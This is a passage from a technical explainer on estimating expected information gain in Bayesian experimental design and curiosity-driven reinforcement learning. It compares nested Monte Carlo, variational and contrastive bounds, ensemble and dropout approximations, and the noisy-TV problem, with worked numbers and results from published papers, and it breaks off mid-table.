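The estimate also cannot exceed log₂ N, which is about 10 bits for 1,000 samples, because the inner average is at least 1/N of the likelihood in the first term. The number of samples needed therefore grows exponentially with the true EIG. If the true EIG is 20 bits, an estimate from 1,000 samples will be less than half the true value.

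Ao and Li tested how this ceiling affects the choice of design, using gradients derived from the reuse estimator. They compared this method with one that samples from the posterior, which needs more simulations but has no such ceiling. When they chose 16 time points for measuring a signalling protein in cells, the reuse method appeared to give the best designs at the higher noise level. When they cut the noise variance a hundredfold, which raised the EIG, the posterior method did best, and the reuse method fell behind a neural-network method that it had beaten at the higher noise level.

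The reuse estimator's bias reverses if each inner average leaves out the hypothesis that produced the result. The other N − 1 hypotheses are independent of that result, so the average estimate is the same as for nested Monte Carlo with N − 1 inner samples. *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (Dinkel, Ana and colleagues, 2026) measured the biases of both versions over 10,000 repetitions on a problem with a known EIG. On average, the leave-one-out estimate was always too high, by an amount that grew faster than the EIG, and the reuse estimate was always too low, by an amount that also grew with the EIG. Leaving one sample out therefore exaggerated the differences between designs, while reusing them all compressed them.

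The contrast was greatest when they chose among 12 ways of loading a metal specimen to learn its material properties. They ran 1,000 simulations per design and reported the estimates in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

| Loading set-up | Reuse | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.66 | 26.19 |
| 10 | 6.34 | 17.68 |
| 5 | 6.42 | 11.68 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The reuse estimator cannot exceed 6.91 nats here, and its estimates for the best set-ups are close to that limit. Neither column gives a usable measurement of the EIG for these set-ups. Both estimators rank set-up 9 first, but the reuse estimator ranks set-up 5 second, while the other ranks it fourth.

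Dinkel and colleagues tested which estimator picks the best design most often, using a problem with 100 unknown parameters and ten designs. The designs' exact EIGs range from 0.54 to 8.49 nats, with the second best at 8.08. They repeated the choice 1,000 times at each simulation budget. Leave-one-out needed fewer simulations than reuse to find the best design reliably. When averaged over 100 simulated noise values per hypothesis, which requires no extra simulations, it needed about a tenth as many simulations as reuse and a hundredth as many as nested Monte Carlo.

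They also tested a procedure that starts with eight samples per design, adds eight at a time, and drops a design once it has looked worse than the current leader with more than 99% confidence in three consecutive rounds. With this procedure, leave-one-out found the best design in all 1,000 runs, and reuse found it in 99.8%. The results for the metal specimen are weaker evidence because nobody knows its true best design. A choice counted as correct if it matched the best design according to the estimates from the full 1,000 simulations, and every run drew from those same simulations.

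Exaggerating the differences between designs helps only if the bias is larger for the better design. Dinkel and colleagues report that this held in most settings, but questions B and F are an exception. With ten samples, the reuse estimator ranks them correctly, averaging 0.483 bits for B and 0.412 for F. Leave-one-out with eleven samples gives the same averages as nested Monte Carlo with ten, so it wrongly ranks F first.

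### Why ranking matters more than the value

An agent that picks the design with the highest estimate only needs the estimates to rank the designs correctly. If every estimate were 5 bits too high, its choices would not change. Dinkel and colleagues estimate the difference between two designs directly and check only whether it is positive. They use the same sampled hypotheses for both designs, so an unusual sample shifts both estimates similarly and much of the random error cancels. This made leave-one-out considerably better at finding the best design. On a drug-concentration problem, reuse had a slight advantage without shared samples, presumably because its estimates vary less, but the advantage disappeared when samples were shared.

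Bias can mislead the agent when it differs between designs. Both estimators can be far from the true value and still be good for choosing a design. On the problem with 100 parameters, reuse cannot reach the best design's 8.49 nats with fewer than about 4,800 samples, yet it nearly always picked that design. For questions B and F, by contrast, biases of 0.05 and 0.11 bits are enough to reverse the order. Random error can also mislead the agent, because the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to have a positive error.

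The value itself matters when the agent compares information with something else. Suppose question B is worth asking only if it provides more than 0.55 bits. Its true value is below that, but an estimate of 0.582 bits would lead the agent to ask it. Overestimates will also make an agent go on too long if it stops only when no question seems worth asking. In such cases a guaranteed lower bound is more useful than an estimate that may err in either direction. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* takes this approach, choosing designs at random from a distribution and optimising a lower bound on their average value that holds with high probability despite the finite sample.

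### Bounds without nested sampling

Some problems allow a program to bound the EIG on both sides without any inner loop. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* derives such bounds from signal-to-noise ratios. In the simplest case, a set of readings equals some function of the unknown plus Gaussian noise, and a design selects which readings to take. The EIG of the selected readings then satisfies

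$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det S}{\det R} \;\le\; \mathrm{EIG} \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\det C}{\det R}$$

Here R is the noise covariance, C is the covariance of the readings, and S is a matrix built from the gradients of the function and the shape of the prior, all restricted to the selected readings. The upper bound holds because a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance. The lower bound replaces the covariance with a quantity that measures how sharply the probability density of the readings varies.

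For a single direct measurement with a prior variance three times the noise variance, the upper bound is 1 bit whatever the prior's shape, which is the EIG for a Gaussian prior. With a logistic prior, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than a Gaussian, the lower bound is 0.951 bits. The program can therefore place the EIG within 0.05 bits of 1 without sampling.

For more complicated functions, the program estimates the matrices by sampling, with a number of simulations proportional to the sample size N. It can then score any selection of readings with matrix algebra alone, whereas nested Monte Carlo typically needs on the order of N² simulations for each candidate design. The theory also gives an upper bound on the information the agent loses by maximising a signal-to-noise ratio instead of the EIG. This bound is zero when the readings and the unknown are jointly Gaussian.

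The bounds require a smooth joint probability density for the unknown and the readings, and the readings must have finite variance. The formulas for computing the bounds also assume Gaussian noise that is independent of the unknown, and the guaranteed lower bound requires the function's gradients. The eight-hypothesis example does not meet the first condition because its hypotheses and answers are discrete. The method chooses among readings from one fixed experiment, so it does not directly cover designs that change the system, such as the dose of a drug.

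The gap between the bounds widens as the function becomes less linear. The tests simulated a wave measured at up to 200 points, where the unknown was the wave's initial shape and a setting controlled how nonlinear its motion was. In the linear case, the bounds were indistinguishable. With strong nonlinearity, they stayed fairly close for a few measurements but moved apart as more were added.

A second pair of bounds starts from the information in all 200 readings and works down to the information that a selection keeps. These bounds are tighter when the selection is large, but they need the EIG of the full set, which was estimated in the tests by nested Monte Carlo with 1,000 samples in each loop. Any bias in that estimate shifts both bounds but does not change which selection scores highest. Replacing the gradients with a neural network's approximation gave narrower intervals in the strongly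 nonlinear case, but the true EIG is no longer guaranteed to lie inside them.

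## Estimating it with learned approximations

Nested Monte Carlo is slow because it estimates the marginal likelihood afresh for every simulated result. A program can instead train a model, usually a neural network, to approximate the posterior or marginal likelihood for any result. Every training sample then helps with every result, so the computation grows with the sum of the two sample sizes instead of their product. However, the approximation introduces an error that more sampling does not remove. If the direction of that error is known from theory, the estimate is a variational bound, which lies below (or above) the true EIG on average.

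### Learning the posterior

The program simulates many pairs of hypothesis and result, and trains a model q(θ | y, ξ) to give a high probability to the hypothesis behind each result. It then simulates fresh pairs and averages the logarithm of learned posterior over prior:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}\left[\log_2\frac{q(\theta\mid y,\xi)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

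The gap between this and the EIG is the average divergence of the learned posterior from the true one:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y\mid\xi)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta\mid y,\xi)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid y,\xi)\big)\big]$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so the estimate is never too high on average. Barber and Agakov used this bound for noisy communication channels, and *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues, 2019) later applied it to choosing experiments.

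Suppose the model has learned an error rate of 20% for the source in question B, but the true rate is 10%. After a "yes", it gives each of the first four hypotheses a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.05. The estimate is then 0.478 bits instead of 0.531. The error is small, but if the model has learned question F perfectly, it ranks B below F, which has a true value of 0.483 bits.

For the coin flip, the true posterior equals the prior, so the true information gain is zero. A model that wrongly treats the coin as a source that is right 90% of the time gives an estimate of −0.737 bits. A learned posterior can therefore make a good experiment look uninformative, but it cannot make pure noise look informative on average. This guarantee holds only when the model is scored on fresh samples. If the program scores the model on its own training pairs, the model may have memorised them,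 and the estimate can be too high.

### Learning the marginal likelihood

If the program can evaluate the likelihood, it can learn the marginal likelihood instead. It trains a model q(y | ξ) to give a high probability to the simulated results and puts it in place of the true marginal:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\text{marg}}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta,\xi)}{q(y\mid\xi)}\right],\qquad \mathcal{U}_{\text{marg}}(\xi)-\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid\xi)\,\|\,q(y\mid\xi)\big)$$

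This estimate is never too low on average. If the learned model gives the coin a 90% chance of heads, the estimate for question C is +0.737 bits, which ranks a coin flip above question B. An agent that searches for high estimates may therefore favor designs whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

The choice between the two bounds often depends on whether the marginal or the posterior is easier to learn. For example, a person's answer to a survey question may take only a few values while the model of that person has many parameters, so the marginal is easier to learn. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* recommends learning the marginal when the result has far fewer dimensions than the unknown, and the posterior in the opposite case. *Active Inference with People* (2026) uses the learned marginal to choose designs for human participants while the experiment is running, because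 this is faster than nested sampling.

### Learning both the likelihood and the marginal

A program that can only simulate results has no likelihood to put in the numerator. The learned posterior still works, since training it requires only simulated pairs. Alternatively, the program can learn the likelihood as well as the marginal and take the difference of their logarithms. Klein, Neiswanger and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Simulation-Based Inference for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, work out the error:

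$$\text{estimate}-\mathrm{EIG}(\xi)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid\xi)\,\|\,q(y\mid\xi)\big)-\mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid\theta,\xi)\,\|\,q(y\mid\theta,\xi)\big)\big]$$

Neither term is negative, so the difference between them can have either sign. For question B with a learned error rate of 20%, the estimate is too low (0.508 bits) if the learned marginal gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and too high (0.604 bits) if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. The estimate can also be accurate by chance even when both models are bad.

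Training both models well still reduces the error, because the size of the error cannot exceed the sum of the two divergences. But the training loss differs from that sum by a constant that depends on the unknown entropies, so the program cannot infer the size of the error from a low loss. When the list of hypotheses is short, the program can restore the guarantee by averaging its learned likelihood over the list instead of training a separate marginal. The estimate is then a lower bound, which for question B is 0.478 bits.

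### Correcting a learned posterior with samples

Training and sampling reduce some of the error, but not the part that comes from using a model too simple to represent the true posterior. Nested Monte Carlo with importance sampling can correct this by drawing the L inner hypotheses for each result from the learned posterior. Foster and colleagues (2019) call this variational nested Monte Carlo. Like ordinary nested Monte Carlo, it gives estimates that are too high on average, but the bias disappears as L grows.

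Drawing inner samples from even a poor posterior makes the estimate much more accurate. For question B, the average estimate is 1.268 bits with one inner sample from the prior and 0.595 bits with one from the posterior that assumes a 20% error rate. With ten samples from that posterior, it is 0.536 bits.

The estimate becomes a lower bound if the inner average also includes θ₀, the hypothesis that produced the result. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, call this version adaptive contrastive estimation:

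$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACE}}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(y\mid\theta_0,\xi)-\log_2\frac{w_0+w_1+\dots+w_L}{L+1}\right],\qquad w_\ell=\frac{p(y\mid\theta_\ell,\xi)\,p(\theta_\ell)}{q(\theta_\ell\mid y,\xi)}$$

Each w is the reweighted likelihood of one hypothesis. The gap is again an average divergence, this time between two distributions over the L + 1 hypotheses. The first draws all of them independently from the learned posterior. The second draws one, at a random position, from the true posterior and the rest from the learned one. With L = 0, the formula reduces to the learned-posterior bound. With ten samples and the same flawed model, it gives 0.527 bits for question B. Together, the two versions place the true value between 0.527 and 0.536 bits, apart from random error.

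### Contrastive bounds and their ceiling

The simplest contrastive bound needs no training. The program draws the L extra hypotheses, called contrast samples, from the prior, and asks how much better the true hypothesis explains the result than the whole group does on average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PCE}}(\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y\mid\theta_0,\xi)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}p(y\mid\theta_\ell,\xi)}\right]$$

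This is prior contrastive estimation. Like the estimator that reuses samples, it always includes θ₀ in the average, so the estimate is always finite and never exceeds log₂(L + 1) bits.

With 15 contrast samples, the estimate cannot exceed 4 bits. Suppose one experiment reliably shows which of 64 equally likely groups contains the true hypothesis, a gain of 6 bits, and another does the same for 1,024 groups, a gain of 10 bits. Their estimates average 3.78 and 3.99 bits. The ranking is correct, but the estimated difference is only 0.21 bits instead of 4, and random error can easily hide it.

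Using a learned posterior raises the maximum value the estimate can reach. The adaptive version can exceed the learned-posterior bound by up to log₂(L + 1) bits, so it needs few samples when the learned posterior is accurate.

InfoNCE, a related bound from research on how neural networks learn to represent data, works for simulators without a usable likelihood. The program trains a network called a critic to score a result high when it is paired with the hypothesis that produced it and low when it is paired with others. The exponential of the score replaces the likelihood in the formula above. *Optimizing Likelihoods via Mutual Information* (2025) notes that this bound has low variance but the same ceiling, so its bias can be large with few contrast samples. The critic's errors lower the estimate further.

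### What a finite sample can certify

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) shows that a similar ceiling applies to every method that promises a lower bound without assumptions about the distribution. Such a method takes N independent samples of two variables and returns a number that, for every possible distribution, is at most the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%. When N is at least 50, that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with a probability of at least 96%, whatever distribution the samples come from.

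That limit is loose for small values, since it does not rule out certifying 20 bits from about 85 samples. A stricter theorem in the same paper covers the divergence between two distributions when the procedure knows one exactly and can only sample from the other. With high probability, the value it certifies from N samples then stays below log₂ N bits. Mutual information is a divergence of this kind, between the joint distribution of hypothesis and result and the product of their separate distributions. Under these conditions, certifying 20 bits takes at least 2²⁰ samples, or about a million.

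The proof replaces the sampled distribution with a mixture that includes a 1/N share of the known distribution. The mixture's divergence from the known distribution is at most ln N. N samples from the mixture have at least a one in four chance of including none from the added share, and in that case they look exactly like samples from the original. A procedure that must give a correct lower bound for the mixture therefore cannot give one above ln N for the original either.

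McAllester and Stratos call the setting of the stricter theorem arguably awkward. It resembles that of an agent that can evaluate its likelihood but has to sample from its marginal. However, the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every pair of distributions, and an agent that computes EIG has extra knowledge because it chose the prior.

The learned-posterior bound uses what the agent knows about its prior. Suppose there are 2²⁰ equally likely hypotheses, and a trained model gives 99% to its top hypothesis and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all of them. If the top hypothesis is right in all of 1,000 fresh simulations, the agent can be 99% confident that the model is wrong in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Each correct top hypothesis scores almost 20 bits and each mistake about −6.6, so with the same confidence the EIG is at least 19.8 bits. This check takes only 1,000 simulations,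 though training the model may take far more. The million-sample requirement thus applies to methods that rely on sampling the marginal without using knowledge of the prior.

McAllester and Stratos suggest giving up the guarantee when the information is large. Their estimator learns two entropies separately and subtracts them, so its error is a difference of two divergences, as in the previous formula for a learned likelihood and marginal. On synthetic problems, it was more accurate than the variational lower bounds they compared it with.

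### Training the design together with the estimate

So far, the program estimates the EIG of one design, and a separate search decides which design to try next. If designs are continuous, such as doses or measurement times, the program can instead improve the design and the model together by following the gradient of a lower bound on the EIG with respect to both. Foster and colleagues (2020) choose lower bounds because both steps then raise the bound. With an upper bound, the program would have to lower the bound to improve the model and raise it to improve the design.

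Another way to save computation is to train one network for many designs, with the design as an additional input, which researchers call amortisation. Kennamer, Walton and Ihler (2022), in *Design Amortization for Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, train such a network on the learned-posterior bound, which needs only one evaluation of the network per simulated pair. They then put the learned posterior into the two sample-corrected bounds, which need L times as much computation but are tighter. This works because the true posterior is the best solution for all three bounds. Training on the learned-posterior bound also tends to make the learned posterior too spread out instead of too narrow, which suits importance sampling because a narrow distribution can miss hypotheses that matter.

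The accuracy of a shared network's estimate for a design depends on its training data near that design. Klein and colleagues note that if few training designs fall in a region with a high EIG, the model may fail to identify the region as valuable. They therefore keep training the model on the designs their search currently favours, and early in the search they penalise designs that crowd together.

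Amortisation can also replace the search for the best design. A policy is a network that takes in all the designs and results so far and returns the next design. Deep Adaptive Design trains one by maximising a contrastive bound on the total EIG of the sequence. The trained policy chooses each design almost instantly and can plan ahead. In the earlier example, it could learn to ask questions A and D, which are useful only together.

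Training a policy is harder than choosing one design, and methods differ in how they divide the problem. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that the reinforcement-learning version breaks the contrastive bound into a reward for each step and trains a second network to predict future rewards. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) describes ALINE, which trains a policy and a posterior network together and rewards each step by how much it raises the probability that the posterior network assigns to the true value.

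The contrastive ceiling matters more for sequences because information accumulates. *Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) evaluates a finished policy in the usual way, with a contrastive lower bound and a nested Monte Carlo upper bound. The lower bound needs about 100,000 contrast samples per simulated sequence to reach 11.5 nats.

### How accurate and fast these methods are

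In the 2019 comparison, each estimator had the same computational budget on problems whose true EIG was available. The typical errors below, in nats, combine the published bias and variance. In the A/B test, the design is how many people see each of two versions, and in the preference problem, it is an offer that a simulated consumer responds to.

| Estimator | A/B test | Preference |
|---|---|---|
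| Nested Monte Carlo | 2.25 | 0.40 |
| Learned posterior | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Learned marginal | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Learned posterior corrected with samples | 0.08 | 0.11 |

A Gaussian approximation of the posterior did best on the A/B test, with an error of 0.04, because the test's model is linear-Gaussian. On two other problems without a usable likelihood, learning both the likelihood and the marginal gave the smallest error, although this method can overestimate or underestimate the information gain. In theory, the typical error of learned approximations also falls faster, in proportion to T^(−1/2) rather than T^(−1/3) for nested Monte Carlo, where T is the total computation. However, the estimate converges to a biased value unless the model can represent the true distribution.

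The 2020 paper then showed that joint training helped with large designs. For a regression experiment with 400 adjustable numbers, the adaptive contrastive method found a design with an EIG between 16.1 and 20.7 nats, while a two-stage search reached between 7.3 and 9.6. These ranges are wide but do not overlap, so the ranking is clear. On an advertising problem, the two-stage search performed poorly with six or more regions even when given the exact EIG of every design it tried, so much of the gain came from better search rather than better estimates.

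Later results have changed which methods work best, and much of the difference again comes from the search. In studies up to 2025, policies beat methods that update the posterior and optimise the next design after every result. Klein and colleagues attribute this to searches that got stuck on poor designs, so they ran 256 searches in parallel at each step, using only a simulator. On the task of locating two hidden sources in two dimensions by placing ten sensors one after another, a learned posterior combined with a contrastive critic gathered 9.27 nats, against 7.97 for the best published policy. On a problem about how a consumer values baskets of goods, it gathered 15.97 nats, against 13.97 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

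The advantage disappeared in five dimensions, where the same method gathered 3.13 nats and the policy 3.34, probably because the learned posterior was worse. The policy scores also came from an earlier paper, not a new run. The method took about 200 minutes for one run of ten sensors, similar to the 180 minutes needed to train the policy, but the trained policy can be reused for any number of further runs with almost no extra computation.

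*Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (Phillips, Kerrigan and Rainforth, 2026) introduced a method that learns the score of the marginal likelihood, which is the gradient of its logarithm. Given the designs and results, the marginal likelihood does not depend on the policy that chose the designs, so one learned approximation can be used to train any number of policies. The computation needed to learn the approximation is therefore added to the computation needed to train a policy, instead of multiplying it. The paper also compared ways of training policies on an equal budget of about six billion likelihood evaluations. The table gives lower bounds, in nats, on the information from 30 measurements.

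| What the training relied on | Two sources, two dimensions | Ten sources, three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior learned together with the policy | 11.52 | 8.18 |
| Posterior learned beforehand | 11.11 | 7.08 |
| Score learned beforehand | 10.81 | 9.45 |
| Contrast samples | 10.12 | 8.82 |
| Marginal learned beforehand | 4.51 | 3.31 |

The matching upper bounds were at most 0.3 nats higher, so the policies did differ in how much they learned. The posterior methods did best with four unknown coordinates but fell behind with thirty. Phillips and colleagues were surprised that the learned marginal failed, because a marginal should be easier to learn than a posterior over thirty unknowns. It may have failed because the policy was maximising an upper bound, which also rises wherever the learned marginal is inaccurate. The marginal did less badly on two of three tests that involved controlling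 a mechanical system.

Learned posteriors have a weakness too, since a policy trained against an inaccurate one may collect the wrong data. *Action-BED* (Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth, 2026) avoids the posterior by training a second network to make the decision that the data will inform. The policy and the second network are trained together to minimise the expected loss from that decision. If the decision is a single number judged by squared error, the second network only has to learn the posterior's mean. If it is a full probability distribution judged by the logarithmic score, the method reduces to maximising the learned-posterior bound. Rossa and colleagues report that their method often gathered more information than earlier methods, even when they trained it for a different loss.

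Rankings like these deserve some caution. *TestBED* (2026), which presents a toolkit for running many of these methods under common conditions, reports that results varied widely between tasks and that details such as the policy's architecture could matter more than the choice of method. Policies with similar EIG could also differ substantially in how useful their data were afterwards. Designs fixed in advance remained competitive on several standard problems. Klein and colleagues also found a fixed design competitive in a drug-concentration study, where three fixed measurement times gathered 2.56 nats and two trained policies gathered 2.12 and 2.37.

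### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What the program must be able to do | Main computation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested Monte Carlo | Evaluate the likelihood | Many likelihoods per result | Too high |
| Learned posterior | Simulate results | Training one model | Too low |
| Learned marginal | Evaluate the likelihood | Training one model | Too high |
| Learned likelihood and marginal | Simulate results | Training two models | Either direction |
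| Learned posterior corrected with samples | Evaluate the likelihood | Training, then several likelihoods per result | Too high, or too low if θ₀ is included |
| Contrast samples from the prior | Evaluate the likelihood | Many likelihoods per result | Too low, with a ceiling of log₂(L + 1) |
| Contrast samples with a learned critic | Simulate results | Training, then many critic scores per result | Too low, with the same ceiling |
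| Bounds in *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* | Evaluate gradients of a smooth model with Gaussian noise | Matrix algebra | True value lies between two bounds |

The signs in the last column hold only on average and only under the agent's own model, and they don't show how large the error is for a particular design. To bound that error, one can compute a lower and an upper bound for each design being compared. If one design's lower bound exceeds another's upper bound by more than the random error, the first design is better under the model, however badly the networks were trained. If the bounds overlap, more inner samples will narrow the gap, and fewer are needed when the learned posterior is good.

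## Estimating what a neural network will learn, and agents drawn to random noise

When the learner is a neural network, the unknown is usually its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A program that chooses which images to label can pick those whose labels would be most informative about its weights. A reinforcement learning agent often trains a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. The agent can then give itself a bonus, called an intrinsic reward, for actions that would improve the model. Neither system can compute the EIG exactly, and some common substitutes reward an agent for watching random noise.

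### Why the posterior over weights is out of reach

Bayes' rule applies to a network's weights as it does to any other unknown, but applying it exactly is impractical for large networks. Checking how well one setting of the weights explains the data takes a pass through the whole training set, and a network with a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 settings even if each weight could take only two values.

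The second form of the EIG, the entropy of the result minus its average entropy given the unknown, avoids some of the computation because it never uses the updated posterior. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) explain in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that it only needs predictions from networks whose weights are plausible given the data so far. The methods differ mainly in how they get these networks.

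### Dropout and ensembles

BALD, which applies the second form to a model's parameters, began with small models whose posterior is manageable. For a large network, a common approximation is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it makes a prediction. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives the formula for T such passes on an input x:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(x) = H\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y\mid x)\right]-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H\left[p_t(y\mid x)\right]$$

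Suppose that three of five passes assign "yes" a probability of 0.9 on question B and the other two assign it 0.1. The average prediction is 0.58, which has an entropy of 0.981 bits. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the estimated information gain is 0.512 bits. If every pass gives the coin a 50% chance of heads, the estimate for question C is zero.

An ensemble is a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its predictions go into the same formula, and Caron and colleagues show that the result is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members' predictions, which measures how much they disagree. This disagreement would equal the EIG exactly if the ensemble had infinitely many members, each drawn independently from the true posterior.

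An ensemble's estimate of expected information gain is too low on average when the ensemble has few members. With five exact draws from the posterior, the estimate for question B averages 0.432 bits, while the exact value is 0.531. The estimate also cannot exceed log₂ M bits for M members, which is 2.32 bits for five. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, explain that when an ensemble replaces the posterior, exploring reduces to finding out which member produced the data.

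Many exploring agents use a simpler measure, the variance of the members' predictions. If every member assumes the same Gaussian noise, an observation gives at most ½ log₂(1 + variance / noise variance) bits of information about which member is right. This limit is 0.5 bits when both variances are 1, and 1.16 bits when the variance is 0.2 and the noise variance is 0.05. Variance alone would rank the first situation higher, so it is reliable only when the noise is about the same everywhere.

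The networks are not draws from the posterior. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that information about the parameters is only defined if the parameters are random, which is a Bayesian assumption. The estimate can be too high or too low. The dropout rate usually stays fixed as data accumulate, so the passes can still disagree about something the network has seen thousands of times. If half of them give heads a probability of 0.3 and half give it 0.7, the formula gives an expected information gain of 0.119 bits for every flip of a fair coin.

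An ensemble's predictions can also be too similar. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) used an ensemble whose members predict future rewards and learn from shared targets. The variance between members fell to about 10⁻⁷, too small to guide exploration, so the researchers replaced the variance with a bonus based on how often the agent had tried each action.

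Pretraining may also make it harder to tell ignorance from noise. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the correlation between a model's estimates of epistemic uncertainty (what it could still learn) and aleatoric uncertainty (noise) was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. Some correlation is legitimate, because noisy inputs are often also hard to learn. But at 0.985, the epistemic estimate is nearly a measure of noise.

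### Variational posteriors over weights

Another approach is to approximate the posterior over the weights with the best-matching member of a simple family of distributions. Variational Information Maximizing Exploration (VIME), introduced in 2016, gives an agent a reward equal to the divergence between the distributions fitted before and after each observation. If the family contained the true posterior and the fit were perfect, this reward would be the realised information gain, and its average over possible observations would be the EIG.

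The fitted family is often too simple, for example because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose a model has two weights, each with a prior variance of 1, and an experiment measures their sum with a noise variance of 0.01. The true EIG is ½ log₂ 201 = 3.83 bits. After the experiment, the agent knows the sum well but has learned nothing about the difference between the weights. Independent bell curves for the two weights cannot represent this, and the standard fitting rule makes both curves narrow, as if the agent had measured each weight separately. The reward therefore averages 5.95 bits instead of 3.83. A follow-up experiment that measures the difference would also yield 3.83 bits, but the agent estimates only 0.79 bits.

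How the change in beliefs is measured also matters, because VIME gives a reward after every update. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare an action that reveals four unknown bits at once with one that reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If the reward is the divergence, the first action earns 4 bits on average and the second earns 3, so the more informative action earns more. If the reward is instead the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the first earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, so an agent maximising this reward would choose the less informative action even if its posteriors were exact.

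VIME also computes its reward only after the agent has seen the result, whereas an agent that estimates the EIG can plan ahead. Caron and colleagues compared the two approaches on a chain of 50 states with a large reward at the far end, and agents that planned with EIG explored the chain faster than VIME did. Planning with an ensemble was only slightly worse than planning with a Gaussian process, a model whose posterior has a formula, so the ensemble's error did little harm on this task.

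### Prediction error

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991 rewarding a curious agent for observations its model predicts badly. Later versions measure the error on learned features instead of raw images. Another version, random network distillation (RND), trains a network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and gives the agent a larger reward where the copy is poor, which is usually on unfamiliar inputs.

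Prediction error needs only one network, but it isn't an information gain. When the error is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the result, the error the agent expects is the entropy of the result, which equals the EIG plus the noise. The table compares the two rewards in bits, before the agent has asked anything and once it knows the true hypothesis.

| Question | Expected prediction error at the start | EIG at the start | Expected prediction error once known | EIG once known |
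|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reliable answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B, wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 |
| C, coin flip | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

### The noisy-TV problem

Once an agent rewarded for prediction error has learned what it can from A and B, it gets the most reward by flipping the coin forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that finds a television showing static and keeps watching it. The noise may already be in the environment, or the agent may be able to trigger it, as if it held the remote control.

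If the agent doesn't know that the coin is fair, even the true EIG rewards a few flips. With a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the first flip has an EIG of 0.279 bits, the same as treating the first patient in the earlier example, but after a thousand flips the next one has an EIG of only about 0.0007 bits. Caron and colleagues prove that information gain fades whenever the posterior concentrates on the truth. They note that prediction error is not guaranteed to fade when the environment is random. The proof assumes Gaussian noise and an exact posterior whose prior allows for the true dynamics, so it does not cover the ensembles they use in most of their experiments.

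They tested those ensembles on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The noise was constant in one version and greater at high speed and near the valley floor in the other. While the agent moved at random, the ensemble's EIG estimate fell to about zero in both versions, but prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off well above zero.

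They then had agents plan inside the learned model, with either EIG or predictive entropy as the bonus. Within 1,000 steps, the EIG agent solved the task in 18 of 20 runs with uneven noise and 17 of 20 with constant noise, compared with 8 and 10 for the predictive entropy agent. A random agent did not solve it in 10,000 steps. Planning was also necessary with constant noise, where agents that added either bonus to their rewards without planning never solved the task.

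Agents can stay with the noise even when their policies are optimal. Viteri and colleagues study exact optima, with no estimation or learning error, for a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never. At startup, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display switched off. Otherwise the display stays on and shows random colours and digits by a rule the agent already knows. The best policy for a reward based on surprise always skips the inspection, however much weight the agent gives to the future. The best policy for a reward for rarely seen observations also skips it over any period of at least 64 steps. A reward for influence over future observations fails too, because the agent can control the digits.

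Exact information gain leads the agent to inspect if there is a deadline or if later rewards count for less. If the agent adds up information forever without discounting, it gains exactly 2 bits whether it inspects or not. An agent that only listens will eventually hear any alarm that rings. A long silence never proves that the alarm won't ring, but it makes a later alarm ever less likely, so the agent's average uncertainty falls to zero. The undiscounted total is therefore exact but gives the agent no reason to prefer the better experiment.

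### When the gain from noise is real

The true EIG of the coin flip is zero only because the unknown is which of the eight hypotheses is true. If the unknown is how the coin landed, looking at it removes one bit of uncertainty.

| Unknown | EIG of the first flip | EIG of the thousandth flip |
|---|---|---|
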